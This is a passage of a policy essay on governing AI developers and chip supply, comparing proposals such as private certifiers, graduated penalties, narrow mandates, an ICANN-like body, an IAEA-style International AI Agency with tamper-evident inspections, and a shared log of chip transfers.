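Ball proposes a different kind of competition, in which private bodies certify AI developers and the developers choose among them. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He fears that a single government regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" for every profession that AI threatens. That fear is reasonable, but his system resembles the certificate market before browser makers became strict, when careful certificate authorities had little advantage. Ball would have the government authorise and supervise the certifiers to prevent a race to the bottom. Standards would then depend mostly on that supervision, as they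 now depend on browser makers in the certificate market, so his proposal would partly bring back the central regulator he fears.

Penalties should also vary in severity. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The systems that lasted for generations tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, and several overlapping authorities. Browser makers have struggled without smaller penalties, and the US Entity List has a similar problem. A cloud company that keeps poor records could first face extra audits, then a delay in new shipments, and only then a ban. Officials would be more willing to use the first two than a ban, and might have used them against Megaspeed long before November 2026.

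A narrow mandate protects a controller from pressure. ICANN could refuse Ukraine partly because its job was to keep an accurate list, not to punish governments. Chip officials have much more freedom, since "national security and foreign policy" can cover almost any reason for a decision. Congress could list the facts they may consider and forbid them to trade approval for money. But a narrow rule leaves gaps, as the advice that excluded cloud access did for 17 years, so lawmakers would need to review it regularly. In the CircleID article, Chris McElroy worries that technical bodies "inevitably become proxies" for political disputes. ICANN's refusal is evidence against that inevitability, though governments can also go around a narrow mandate, as American courts do when they order Verisign to suspend a .com name.

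### Does AI need its own ICANN?

An ICANN for AI would lack the shared incentive that makes ICANN work. Resolver operators follow ICANN's list of top-level domains because everyone gains from using the same one. A developer gains nothing from putting its model on a common list, and loses a lot if the body that keeps the list can take away its chips. That body would therefore need the power to compel developers to comply, whereas ICANN has no such power over resolver operators. It would also need a stronger appeals process than ICANN's, since the winners of reviews over .africa and .web never got their domains.

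The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a closer model for a body that has to check on unwilling participants. Ansari describes a proposal for a similar International AI Agency, and argues that its equipment would need to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. That standard is more realistic, because inspectors can act on a broken seal. The hard part would be getting the United States and China to admit inspectors. Vermeer thinks such an agency would also have to offer countries the benefits of AI, so that they had less reason to build dangerous systems themselves. It could offer computing power in return for inspections, which would be most valuable to countries while good chips are scarce.

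Keeping one accurate record is the part of ICANN's work that carries over, and a smaller body could start doing it sooner. It could log chip transfers and set common standards for auditors, while governments would still decide who may buy chips. Sellers, insurers and lenders would have some use for a reliable record of where chips are, so the log would not depend entirely on compulsion.
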